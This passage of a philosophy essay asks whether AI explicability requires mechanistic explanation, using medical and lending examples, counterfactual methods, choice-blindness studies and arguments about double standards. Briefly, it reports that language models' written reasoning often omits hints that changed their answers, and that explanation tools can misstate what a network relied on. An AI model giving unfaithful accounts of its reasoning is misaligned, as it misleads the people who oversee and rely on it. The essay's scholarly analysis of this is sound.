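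The first premise, that every explanation has to be for something, is open to question. Ursin and colleagues think that patients mostly want explanations to satisfy their curiosity. Curiosity doesn't normally create much of a duty, and they point out that a doctor who spends too long on the details of a machine may neglect other patients. But if a court's software has classed someone as dangerous and she has no appeal left, many people would still think that she deserves an explanation, even though she can't do anything with it. A defender can answer that understanding is itself a purpose. That keeps the first premise but makes the third harder to defend, since a substitute won't give a person who wants to understand how the system reached its verdict that understanding.

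The second premise is fairly safe. A physician uses an explanation to justify a further test or treatment, and perhaps to defend her choice to colleagues. A patient may want to understand her condition and adjust how she lives. Developers want to find flaws and the root causes of errors, and *To explain or not to explain?*, an article on clinical decision support, recommends explaining a system's inner workings for that purpose.

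Still, a person's position is only a rough guide to her purposes. A case-based study, *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, rejects a "one size fits all" approach because the type and amount of explanation that is useful depend on the tool and the setting. A radiologist on a night shift wants to know whether to trust one result, but when she reviews the year's mistakes, she wants to know what the system keeps getting wrong. A sensible flexible reading of the principle would therefore tie its demands to purposes and treat levels of use as a convenient approximation.

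Most of the dispute is about the third premise, and that depends on the substitutes.

### What a radiologist has to tell a patient

Ursin and colleagues ask how much a patient must learn about an AI system before her consent to an AI-assisted diagnosis is valid. They start from German law, which obliges physicians to tell patients about a procedure's nature, risks, prospects of success and alternatives. They then distinguish four "levels of explicability", which are amounts of information rather than positions from which people deal with a system. They use "intelligibility" more narrowly than Floridi does, to mean knowledge of how AI systems work in general.

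| Level | Question | What the physician must do | In radiology, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Was an AI system used? | Not deceive the patient | Say that software helped to read the scan |
| Intelligibility | How do AI systems generally work? | Communicate the general risks of AI | Say that systems learn from example images and can inherit their biases |
| Interpretability | How does this particular system work? | Identify risks to this patient and to groups she belongs to | Say which diseases it can detect and whose scans it learned from |
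| Explainability | Why did it reach this decision about this patient? | Be prepared to defend or challenge the decision | Show which region of the scan affected the result |

Disclosure is always necessary, but a physician may fail to disclose because she doesn't realise that her imaging software contains AI or because she fears alarming the patient. She should be able to offer the other three levels, but she need not go through all of them every time. How far she goes depends on what the patient wants to know and on the stakes, which Ursin and colleagues measure by how invasive the treatment is, whether it is reversible and whether it could reduce the patient's quality of life. The patient should get all four levels if a system finds lung cancer and the next step is surgery or chemotherapy, but disclosure is enough if a system only estimates a person's age from an X-ray.

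The age example is poorly chosen. Authorities sometimes use such X-rays to decide whether a young migrant counts as a minor, and that decision can shape the rest of the migrant's life even though it involves no surgery. The expert group's criterion, how severe the consequences of a wrong output would be, works better here than the three medical criteria.

In the scheme of Ursin and colleagues, disclosure and intelligibility require no mechanistic explanation. Neither does the information they want patients to receive at the level of interpretability, although they define interpretability partly as being able to predict a model's output by understanding its inner workings. Patients should hear about the source of the data, the character of the training set, the system's accuracy and how it was tested, and the physician's role in the final diagnosis. All of this comes from records and tests.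 For example, if a system can recognise fifteen diseases and doctors suspect a patient has a sixteenth, telling her so gives her important information without explaining how the system works.

At the top level, Ursin and colleagues describe the obstacle as the lack of a causal explanation linking input and output. One method they recommend does supply the causal steps. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training images, finds the few most similar to a new scan and assigns the label that most of them share, so a doctor can truthfully say that it reported cancer because most of the similar images showed cancer. Ursin and colleagues add that such models are less accurate than deep networks. (The readable pneumonia model was as accurate as its rivals, but it worked on a table of 46 variables, not on images.) For deep networks they recommend counterfactuals and heat maps, among other methods,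 neither of which identifies the causal steps. The scheme therefore calls for the most explanation for the lung cancer patient, who has the most at stake, but for the more accurate systems it accepts substitutes for a causal explanation.

### A refused loan

Counterfactual explanations are the easiest substitute to study, because a small example shows everything that goes into one. Take an invented lender that scores applicants by

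$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt}$$

with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and that approves anyone with a score of 40 or more. An applicant with an income of 50 and debts of 25 scores 100 − 75 = 25, so the lender refuses her. With debts of 20 she would have scored 100 − 60 = 40. With an income of 57.5 and her actual debts she would have scored 115 − 75 = 40. So there are two simple counterfactual explanations of the refusal: she would have got the loan if she had owed £20,000, or if she had earned £57,500.

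An adviser could find these numbers without the formula, by submitting trial applications and seeing only "approved" or "refused". Suppose he leaves the debts at 25 and tries an income of 60, which the lender approves. It refuses at 55, approves at 57.5 and refuses at 56.25. Each trial halves the remaining range, so he soon closes in on 57.5. Then he leaves the income at 50 and varies the debts. The lender approves at 15 and 20 but refuses at 22.5 and 21.25, so he closes in on 20. The same method would work on a neural network with a billion weights, as long as its decisions don't flip back and forth as income rises.

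With many variables this gets slow, because there are so many combinations to try. Wachter and colleagues turn the search into an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \left(f_w(x') - y'\right)^2 + d(x_i, x')$$

Here $x_i$ is the applicant's real data and $x'$ is an altered version. The model $f_w$ has weights $w$, which stay fixed, and $y'$ is the output she wanted, in this case 40. The squared term measures how far the model's output for the altered application is from $y'$, and $d$ measures how far the altered application is from her real one. The number $\lambda$ sets the relative importance of the two. In practice the software solves for $x'$ repeatedly, increasing $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. This reverses training, which holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights.

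For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x_i, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_{i,k} - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where the sum runs over the variables $k$, such as income and debt. $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation, meaning the median distance between people's values of that variable and the middle value. Dividing by it makes a given change count for less if the variable differs a lot between people. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, tends to favour changing one or two variables a lot over changing all of them slightly, which keeps the explanation short.

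The choice of distance affects which counterfactual the applicant is given. If the deviation is 15 for income and 5 for debt, the rise in income has a distance of 7.5/15 = 0.5 and the cut in debt a distance of 5/5 = 1, so the closest counterfactual is that she would have succeeded with a higher income. If both deviations are 10, the distances are 0.75 and 0.5, and the closest counterfactual is that she would have succeeded with less debt. Both counterfactuals are true whichever deviations are used. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, partly because the closest one may involve something a person cannot change.

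A counterfactual can serve two of the three listed purposes quite well. It shows the applicant what to change, and it may also give her grounds to contest the decision. If she owes £20,000 but the lender has recorded £25,000, she was refused the loan because of that mistake.

### What the counterfactual leaves out

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network, with 941 weights, that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance test score. They searched for the changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. Their first distance measure ignored the variables' different scales, and for one student the search returned a grade average of 8.4, although American averages normally stop at 4. The distance measure described above gave sensible results. One black student would have had an average prediction if the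 entrance score had been 33.5 instead of 28 and the student had been "white". The change of race shows that the prediction for this student depended on race, which the researchers could discover without interpreting any of the weights.

For the white students, the counterfactuals changed only the entrance score, but race may still have affected their predictions. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

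Suppose that the lender in the loan example also deducts 6 points from applicants in certain postcodes, including the applicant's. Her score is now 19, and the lender can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with debts of £18,000 (100 − 54 − 6 = 40). That statement leaves out the postcode deduction, which is why debts of £20,000 are no longer low enough. An adviser could discover the deduction by submitting two trial applications with her income and debts of £20,000, one with her own address and one with an address in a postcode that the lender doesn't penalise. The lender would refuse the first, which scores 34, and approve the second, which scores 40. But the adviser would have to think of varying the address, just as the pneumonia researchers could have tested their network only for patterns that they already suspected.

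A counterfactual also describes the model, not the world. Wachter and colleagues trained another network to estimate the risk of diabetes, and one of its counterfactuals was that if a woman's insulin level had been 154.3, her risk score would have been 0.51. This doesn't mean that a drug bringing her insulin to that level would change her risk of diabetes, because the method treats the variables as independent and doesn't model what causes what. Likewise, the loan applicant may raise her income by changing jobs and find that the lender has updated its model.

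Counterfactuals face a further problem in radiology, because changing an image so slightly that people barely notice can often make a network classify it quite differently. The altered image is formally a counterfactual at a very small distance from the original, but it is useless as an explanation. Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that counterfactuals needed more research before anyone could rely on them as explanations for images. Ursin and colleagues describe a version that greys out a region of the scan to see whether the classification changes. This avoids invisible changes, but a scan with a grey patch may be unlike anything the network has learned from, so the classification could change because of the patch rather than the tissue it hides.

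### Explaining as communication

The sociologist Elena Esposito makes a more general case for doing without the mechanism. *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (Esposito, 2023) treats explaining as a form of communication. She follows the German social theorist Niklas Luhmann, who held that listeners construct their own understanding from what a speaker offers rather than receiving the speaker's thoughts. Someone who asks for an explanation therefore needs the matter put another way, with additional details that address her question, rather than access to the speaker's thoughts or neurons. The explanation succeeds if she then understands enough to respond, object or elaborate.

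Esposito calls a system transparent if its users can follow its operations, and explainable if it can give them explanations that make sense to them. A system can therefore be explainable without being transparent. A separate program can produce the explanations afterwards, in words, pictures or examples, and different users can get different ones. Esposito accepts that these explanations will usually draw on different information from what the system used.

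This is a good description of a successful explanation, but it is too weak as a standard for explicability because a false explanation can meet it. Suppose the invented lender's chatbot tells the refused applicant that her short employment history counted against her. She understands this and objects that she was on parental leave, and the chatbot replies sensibly about how she could build up a longer record. The explanation passes Esposito's test. But the lender's formula uses only income and debt, so the applicant could spend two years in the same job and be refused again.

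Esposito acknowledges that a successful explanation does not guarantee that people will use an algorithm's results in the right way. The applicant's problem is more basic, because the explanation she heard was untrue of the system that refused her. Esposito could fairly reply that explanations are supposed to give people a form of control and that a false one gives none, but this makes truth a condition of success again. To give the applicant that control, the claim about which changes would alter the decision must be true, though a false or missing claim about the internal steps would do her no harm.

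User satisfaction is a poor sign of whether an explanation is true. Ursin and colleagues report on a system by Gale and co-workers that writes short reports on X-rays of hip fractures. On a ten-point scale, physicians gave heat maps 4.4, written reports 7.0, and the two together 8.8. Ursin and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations should include words as well as pictures. That may be right, but the physicians were rating how good the explanations seemed to them, and they could have given the same ratings to a fluent report that had little to do with how the network worked. An explanation that seems good may not be enough even for practical purposes. *When time is of the essence* (Wabro, Herrmann and Winkler, 2024) notes that recent studies have found shortcomings in how well explainable systems achieve their aims, which include better diagnoses and greater trust.

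### Today's patient and later ones

Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, divide the purposes of explanation differently, between current and future patients. A doctor in a busy intensive care unit has to sort a patient into the right group and act. For this, they argue, it is usually enough to know that the system is more accurate than any other available tool. They add that its accuracy justifies using it on patients as a group, but a doctor cannot tell from an accuracy figure when the system is wrong about one of them.

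Future patients need more, because medicine improves when people find out why things happen. For example, a system may learn from the type of X-ray machine instead of from the lungs, and then do badly at a hospital with different machines. A causal theory of the disease helps people see which data should matter and which are only correlated with it. Theory isn't enough either. Doctors used to give dopamine to prevent acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function, because dopamine increases urine flow. Trials later linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths.

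Pierce and colleagues want a causal explanation of the disease for the sake of future patients. A mechanistic explanation would explain the network instead, though it could help by showing that the network relied on the X-ray machine. Their argument therefore gives researchers a reason to study the causes of disease, but only an indirect reason to look inside AI systems.

They do make one demand that every doctor could use, that the words in a system's output have a clear meaning. A review they cite found 44 different definitions of acute kidney injury in the models that predict it. Most of the models were described as following one widely accepted standard, but their developers interpreted it in different ways, and most of the interpretations ignored urine output, the standard's strongest predictor of how patients will do. A doctor who reads that her patient has a high risk of "acute kidney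 injury" may not know what the system has predicted, and so may not know what to do. Developers can fix this without explaining the network, by publishing the definition and how they turned it into code.

### Which claims can an outsider check?

The most serious problem for the flexible reading is that a substitute for a mechanistic explanation may be wrong about why a system did what it did, and nobody may be able to tell without examining the mechanism.

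What the principle can ask for depends on what the explanation claims. Suppose the lender says, "We refused you because your debts were too high for your income." This could be a counterfactual, meaning that lower debts or a higher income would have changed the result, which one trial application can confirm. It could be a justifying reason, meaning that lending to people with such debts is unwise. The applicant can dispute that with facts about who repays loans, whatever the software did. Or it could be a claim about the mechanism, meaning that the system calculated the ratio of her debts to her income and found it above some limit, say 40%. That claim is false, because the formula computes no such ratio.

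In this case an outsider could still catch the error. Under a 40% limit, someone with debts of 25 would need an income of 62.5. The adviser submits an application with an income of 60 and debts of 25, and the lender approves it, which refutes the explanation based on the ratio. Outside tests can therefore expose some false claims about mechanisms. Researchers have used such tests to show that models' written reasoning often leaves out a hint that changed the answer.

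They can't confirm the true ones. Another lender might first work out what an applicant would have left after paying her debts, double it, and subtract the debts once more:

$$2 \times (\text{income} - \text{debt}) - \text{debt} = 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt}$$

The two lenders give the same score to every possible applicant. The statement "The system considered what you would have left after your debts" is true of only one of them, and no number of trial applications would reveal which. But an applicant has little reason to care, because she and everyone else would get the same decision from both.

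People would rarely need the mechanism to judge how a system treats them if they could try every input, but they can't. The pneumonia model had 46 variables, which would give about 70 trillion combinations even if each had only two possible values. Knowing the mechanism is valuable mainly because it lets people predict what a system will do in cases that nobody has tested. The adviser hasn't found a deduction for certain postcodes, but he could confirm that there is none by reading the lender's formula.

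The substitutes for a mechanistic explanation differ in how much an outsider can check. An outsider here is someone who can send inputs, compare outputs and read whatever records the company releases.

| Substitute | What an outsider can check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and records | Whether the records are consistent and the definitions clear | Whether the records are complete |
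| Counterfactual explanation | Whether the stated change really alters the output, with one query | Whether something that nobody varied also matters |
| Reliability evidence | Error rates, on new cases with known outcomes | Whether this patient is one of the errors; conditions unlike the tests |
| Justifying reasons | Whether they are good reasons | Whether they had anything to do with the output |
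| Heat map or importance score | Whether changing the highlighted inputs changes the output | The steps by which those inputs had their effect |
| Written reasoning | Whether it omits an influence that someone thought to test | Whether it gives the actual causes |

Checking a counterfactual takes one query, but the company has to allow queries, and a loan applicant who submits thirty trial applications may have her account closed. Wachter and colleagues computed their counterfactuals with an optimiser that follows the model's gradients, which show how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Someone outside the company usually cannot obtain these gradients. In practice, the company finds the counterfactual and the applicant has to trust it, unless an auditor can check.

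So the third premise is true for a person who wants to change or contest a decision. It is doubtful for someone who wants to know the system's actual reasons, and for a developer or auditor looking for harmful patterns nobody has thought of. Clever testing may find some of these patterns, but knowing the mechanism would help a great deal. A defender of the full flexible reading might answer that the principle cannot demand what nobody can supply. That doesn't quite work, because the Pittsburgh group had the option of not using the network.

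### How medical ethicists divide

*The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, *BMC Medical Ethics*, 2024) reviews the arguments about AI-based decision support in medicine. A search for peer-reviewed papers in English from 2016 to 2024 returned 1,662 results, of which 44 took a reasoned position on whether explainability is an ethical requirement. Seventeen of these papers support the requirement, while the other 27, including the paper by Ursin and colleagues, reject a general requirement.

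According to the abstract, 14 of the 44 papers make the level of explainability depend on context, though the results section counts 13. That context includes the risk of the decision, the standard of care that patients would otherwise get, and the values of patients and doctors. These papers come closest to the flexible reading, but they are a minority. The largest group, 17 papers, requires no explanation of individual outputs, and many of these papers call instead for statistical validation and openness about risks and benefits.

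These counts don't show who is right. The review also covers only health care, and one person did the screening, which according to earlier research can miss up to 13% of the relevant papers. Freyer and colleagues count a paper as favouring a requirement for explainability if it calls for either a model that is readable by design or an explanation method added to an opaque one. Most of the added methods in use, such as heat maps and counterfactuals, are not mechanistic. Only three of the 17 papers in favour insist on readable models. The other 14 accept added methods, and so would accept something less than a mechanistic explanation.

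In the three exceptions, Afnan, Hatherley, Quinn and their respective co-authors argue that added explanations are unreliable and can create false confidence. Some opponents of requiring explanations agree, but they conclude that medicine should stop asking for explanations and rely on testing, whereas Afnan, Hatherley and Quinn conclude that hospitals should use only models that people can read.

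## Do we ask human decision-makers for mechanistic explanations?

A physician who sends a pneumonia patient home can give her reasons, but nobody can describe the brain activity that led to her decision, and no hospital would dismiss her for lacking that explanation. Opponents of strict explanation requirements conclude that it is unfair to ask more of software. Defenders of the principle of explicability reply that human decisions are easier to understand than this example suggests, or that machines carry risks that people do not.

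### Reasons rather than neurons

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) make the best-known version of the complaint in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour: by what something is made of (the physical stance), how its parts work together (the design stance), or what it believes and wants (the intentional stance). Suppose that Mary stays in on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. That explains her evening very well without mentioning her brain, and a complete record of her neurons would not help a friend who wondered where she was.

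Official decisions work in much the same way. A judge who explains a sentence says which facts counted and how heavily, but not how her brain did the weighing. In 2018 the House of Lords AI Committee wanted to keep AI away from decisions with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". Zerilli and colleagues object that this holds machines to a standard that people in the same jobs cannot meet, and that it could keep out systems that decide better. Their argument comes to this:

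1. We accept explanations from human decision-makers that cite reasons and leave out the inner workings.
2. How much explanation a decision requires depends on what is at stake, and not on whether a person or a machine makes it.
3. So where reasons are enough from a person, they are enough from a machine.

They favour a legal right to an explanation. They would accept a stricter standard for machines if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

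Zerilli and colleagues use car insurance to illustrate the reasons a machine could give. The insurer could tell a driver how much her age and night driving counted, what share of similar drivers got the cheapest rate, or what happened to a similar past customer. It could also give her a counterfactual explanation, telling her that she would have got the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

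If statements like these count as reasons, the argument supports the flexible reading, at least for professional users and the people affected. Under the principle, we would then require of the insurer's software roughly what we already require of a judge. But these statements describe how the output varies with the input, which doesn't by itself show that the software *had* a reason.

People's stated reasons are often not what moved them. A principle that requires true reasons may therefore rule out many judges and doctors, as well as machines if they cannot have reasons. If we exempt people from this requirement, it becomes hard to say why a machine should be excluded for having no reasons, and the principle starts to look arbitrary.

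### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to gather evidence about false reasons. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, he secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead.

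Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. They caught no more than 26% of the swaps, even when every later sign of detection was counted. Unlimited time to choose helped somewhat. The similarity of the two faces made no difference.

In most of the other trials, people explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, which cannot have caused the choice. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they liked the dark hair. Other explanations fitted only the original face, so some trace of the real choice had survived. Many were general enough to fit either face. Raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap, and found no difference between those and explanations of real choices.

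So a person can give a false reason as confidently as an ordinary one, and a listener may have no way to tell. This doesn't show that people's reasons for their real choices are usually false, since nobody had tampered with those choices. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) also found a limit to the effect in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. They asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a ten-point scale, then showed them three of their ratings shifted by three points. The participants missed nearly 41% of the changes. But when they learned that some ratings had been altered and tried to recall the originals, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials.

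Choosing a pretty face also differs greatly from deciding to admit a patient, because it takes no training, has no right answer and leaves no record. A doctor who says she admitted a patient because of low blood pressure is citing a number that her colleagues can look up, and they can judge whether it was a good reason. That makes her stated reason much more useful than a remark about someone's hair. But it doesn't prove that the number led to her decision, since she might have decided when she first saw the patient and found the number afterwards.

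Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people worry more about algorithms than about human decision-makers because they mistakenly believe they understand how other humans decide (reported in Young 2022). If they are right, people demand more explanation from machines partly because of an illusion, though there could still be good grounds for demanding it.

### Are doctors violating the principle every day?

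Adams turns the comparison into an objection that his own defence of explicability has to survive:

1. If explicability is a principle, then any unintelligible, unaccountable decision-making in medicine violates principlism.
2. Clinicians consistently make decisions in that way.
3. So if explicability is a principle, clinicians consistently violate principlism.

Adams thinks nobody should accept this conclusion. Doing so would be like studying the ethics of skin grafts and then condemning doctors in every specialty on that basis. He calls this "principle overreach". But if the defender avoids overreach by restricting the principle to AI, she seems to be applying a double standard. She therefore has to reject one of the premises.

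The second premise looks doubtful because it claims that clinicians' decisions are both unaccountable and unintelligible. These decisions are accountable in the ordinary sense, since a named doctor makes them, a hospital employs her, and the patient can complain or sue. An opponent can drop the claim about accountability and argue that being unintelligible is bad enough, since explicability requires both intelligibility and accountability. That argument depends on what "unintelligible" means. If a decision is intelligible only when someone can explain it mechanistically, no human decision is intelligible, but most clinical decisions are if giving reasons is enough.

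This lets a defender of the flexible reading answer the syllogism quickly. A strict reading has no such answer unless it applies only to machines. But anyone who gives this answer must either accept from machines the kinds of explanation she accepts from clinicians or say what makes machines different.

### Asking more of machines on purpose

Adams names Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh as philosophers who reject the first premise. They defend a double standard, and one of their arguments starts from the October 2018 crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max, which killed all 189 people on board. A control program relied on a single sensor for the angle of the aircraft. When the sensor malfunctioned, the program pushed the nose down.

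One could explain this from the intentional stance by saying that the program "believed" the nose was too high. An engineer who wants to prevent the next crash learns little from that. She needs to know that a single faulty sensor was enough to produce the false "belief". Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can inspect and change a program's design far more easily than a brain, and that they are responsible for the design because they chose it. So by default we should ask for explanations of the design, at least where providing them takes reasonable effort.

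The argument is convincing for engineers and investigators, who were already the hardest cases for the flexible reading, but it doesn't show that passengers need the same explanation. The Boeing program also followed rules that engineers had written, so a design explanation was available to anyone with access to the code. We can therefore learn little from the crash about what to demand when nobody has such an explanation.

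Their other argument deals with neural networks. Imagine an image classifier that takes in 1,200 pixel values and decides whether there is a dog in the picture. Suppose that its decision depends heavily on an intermediate quantity such as

$$\frac{x_1^7 \, x_4 \, \sqrt[3]{x_5}}{x_2^3}$$

where $x_1$, $x_2$ and so on are the colours of individual pixels. The formula is artificial, but it makes the difficulty plain. Nobody can say what the network "believes" about dogs when this number is high. Someone might discover that the answer would have changed if pixel 2 had been blue, but that will probably not help her to predict the answer for the next picture. Dennett allows us to ascribe beliefs to a system only if doing so helps us predict what it will do. So a network like this has no reasons to give, and the equal treatment that Zerilli and colleagues propose is not available.

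Later work on language models suggests that this is too pessimistic for some networks. The "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are at least something like a belief whose content people can name. But the same model also has correction terms that nobody could interpret, and these fit the dog example rather well.

Günther and Kasirzadeh say that when a network has no reasons we can name, we must turn to its design to explain it. But a useful mechanistic explanation is usually missing in these cases too, as it was for the pneumonia network. The argument therefore gives us a reason to keep such networks out of important decisions, or to look for some assurance other than an explanation. It doesn't settle which, because Günther and Kasirzadeh allow that other considerations, such as the benefits of a powerful but opaque system, can override their default.

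Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, denies that asking more of machines is a double standard, because the same standard applies to everyone and is harder for machines to meet. He grants that people may be just as opaque as AI, but he is concerned with what the opaque processes are liable to do. Human processes evolved slowly and are much the same from person to person, so we know roughly how people go wrong. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and may fail in ways that nobody has seen before. If some new kind of human were as changeable and as indifferent to our concerns, Hill says, we shouldn't entrust decisions to them either.

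The asthma rule illustrates Hill's point. Doctors make plenty of mistakes, but it is hard to imagine one who thinks that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia. A hospital that hires a physician can assume she has a great deal of such background knowledge. Hill is rather generous when he calls human opacity "safe", given how much harm unconscious prejudice does, though he could answer that we at least know to look for it. His argument supports checking machines more thoroughly than people. But the check may not have to include a mechanistic explanation, because tests might also reveal unfamiliar errors.

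### Can a doctor's training explain her decision?

Adams prefers to reject the second premise. He takes his main idea from the philosopher Uwe Peters. An expert's snap judgement may rest on good reasons even if she can't explain it, because the professional norms she absorbed in training guide her without conscious thought. We can find those reasons by studying the environment that formed her. Adams sees no reason to prefer an explanation that the decision-maker gives us to one that we find ourselves. He adds that some injustices can only be explained by widespread habits and practices that no individual decision-maker is aware of.

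He thinks this route isn't available for AI. People define a model's inputs, label its data and set its thresholds, but nothing reliably ties its outputs to norms that anyone has thought through and endorsed.

The pneumonia project shows that we can explain AI, at least partly, with the sort of social explanation that Adams recommends for people. The doctors there explained the asthma rule by describing how hospitals treated asthmatics, which they worked out without looking inside any network. A model's design history, such as the choice to train it only on inpatients, can also help.

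Doctors' decisions and the model's predictions still differ, but more in how they can be justified than in how well they can be understood. The norm "treat asthmatics with pneumonia urgently" both explains why a doctor admits an asthmatic and gives a good reason for doing so. The same norm explains why the model rated asthmatics low-risk, but it gives no reason to send them home. The model had learned from the results of urgent treatment without learning that asthmatics needed it. Developers can narrow this gap by training a model on decisions that doctors made under an accepted standard. Even then, the model may match those decisions by relying on something irrelevant, such as the type of X-ray machine.

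Adams's reply has a further weakness: a norm explains a practice better than it explains a single decision. Suppose two patients of the same age arrive with pneumonia and similar test results. The physician admits one and sends the other home. Her training explains why she checked their breathing and blood pressure, and perhaps why she admits about a third of such patients. It doesn't explain why she sent *this* man home, which is what he wants to know. A norm as definite as "admit anyone with a systolic pressure below 60" can explain a single admission, but only if she was following it, and we would need evidence that she was.

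Researchers can get such evidence with methods much like those used on opaque software. Hancock, Mason and Murphy (2012), in *Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations*, gave eight doctors 45 patient scenarios each and asked whether they would diagnose suspected heart failure. The pattern of answers let the researchers separate the factors that influenced the diagnoses from those that didn't. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a study protocol from 2007, describes a similar method and warns that the resulting statistical model predicts a physician's judgements without necessarily showing what the physician was thinking. An importance score for a neural network has the same strengths and the same limitation. If a found explanation of this kind makes a doctor's decisions intelligible, it is hard to see why it shouldn't do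 the same for a machine's. The machine is also easier to study, because researchers can test it on 45,000 scenarios without fatigue affecting its answers.

Peters has another argument for the difference that fits single decision-makers better. When people state their reasons, they commit themselves. If a recruiter says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. To avoid that, she tends to make her later decisions match what she said. Peters cites follow-up studies to the face experiment in which people who had defended the wrong face later chose it when they saw the pair again. An explanation program attached to a neural network doesn't change the network's later decisions in this way. It may report that the network relied on a prisoner's age when it really used his ethnicity, and the network will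 carry on using ethnicity.

That is an advantage of human reason-giving, but a reason that starts to guide the recruiter tomorrow doesn't explain why she turned down the first applicant today. Committing to a bad reason can also make her later decisions worse. Language models complicate the contrast slightly, because a reason that a model has stated can affect its later answers in the same conversation, though this effect is much weaker than that of a professional reputation.

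### The neuroradiologist and the network

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) defends trust in opaque AI against the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who argues that scientists cannot properly take responsibility for results from AI whose workings they don't know. Peters replies that scientists' own minds are opaque too, so if opacity ruled out trust, nobody could trust a scientist.

Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who makes a preliminary diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from a patient's brain scans. She supports it by pointing to amyloid plaques (clumps of protein) in a particular region. She adds that she trained on thousands of scans under rigorous scientific norms and that her past classifications have been highly accurate. Peters thinks this is a strong justification, and that an opaque model could in principle come with a similar one. Software can highlight the part of the scan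 that most affected the output, and the developers can describe the model's training and publish its accuracy.

Koskinen denies that such software provides justifying reasons, because it doesn't let researchers check whether the classifications are morally and socially acceptable. Peters answers that developers can use it to see whether race or gender affected an output. They can also test the highlighting, for instance by masking the highlighted region to see whether performance drops, or by comparing several explanation methods. He accepts that no single method is foolproof and asks developers to combine them.

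His comparison works well for the training and the accuracy, where the model's developers may have better records than the neuroradiologist, but less well for the plaques. She identifies something that doctors recognise as a sign of the disease, whereas a heat map only marks an area. Whoever looks at the map has to identify the plaque there and assume that the network was responding to it. If the network was responding to a flaw in the image at the same spot, the map could look identical, and masking the area wouldn't distinguish the two because it would remove both.

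But the neuroradiologist cannot always point to something either. Radiologists can tell abnormal mammograms from normal ones better than chance after a momentary glimpse. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, tested this with 23 radiologists, using mammograms that included earlier ones reported as normal from women who later developed breast cancer. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, found the effect again with half a second's viewing, though the signal was weak. According to *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, the impression sometimes seems to come from the image as a whole rather than from any lesion the radiologist could locate.

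A radiologist with such an impression is in much the same position as the opaque model without its heat map. She can cite her training and her record, and say that the scan looks wrong. A colleague might reasonably order another scan on that basis, but he would want more before operating.

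## Can evidence of reliability take the place of explanation?

When a radiologist with a good record says that a mammogram looks wrong, her record is reason enough for a colleague to order another scan. Some philosophers of medicine would trust software on the same basis, and for decisions beyond ordering another scan. They argue that a hospital may use an AI system if tests show that it is right often enough, even if nobody, including the developer, can explain its outputs. If they are right, a principle of explicability that requires no mechanistic explanation at any level of use gives up nothing important.

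### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this position in 2019. He compares doctors with structural engineers. An engineer can explain her choice of a girder by its materials and the loads on it, because people understand fairly completely what holds a bridge up. Doctors often can't explain their treatments this way. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) collects other writers' examples, which also include penicillin and electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression.

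Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group.

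London concludes that where doctors know little about causes, careful testing is a better ground for trust than explanation. A hospital that chooses a readable model over a more accurate one will miss some diagnoses, and he calls a blanket preference for readable models a "lethal prejudice". He would require more than a good score before trusting a system. Developers should test it on several datasets and run trials that compare it with usual care and measure patient outcomes. Regulators should approve it only for the exact task on which it passed testing, as they approve a drug for particular conditions, and auditors should keep checking it.

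This history refutes the view that doctors must never rely on something they can't explain. Hatherley and colleagues concede this, but point out that readable systems may still have advantages that justify preferring them.

The comparison with drugs is also weaker than it seems. Doctors don't know how lithium acts on the patient, whereas with an opaque network they don't know how the tool arrived at its advice. A trial of lithium tests the same tablet that the next patient will swallow, so even if the drug harms some groups, the doctor knows what she has given them. A network gives different advice to different patients, and a trial tests whatever mixture of advice its participants received. If the advice is badly wrong for one small group, the average result can still look excellent.

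### Computational reliabilism

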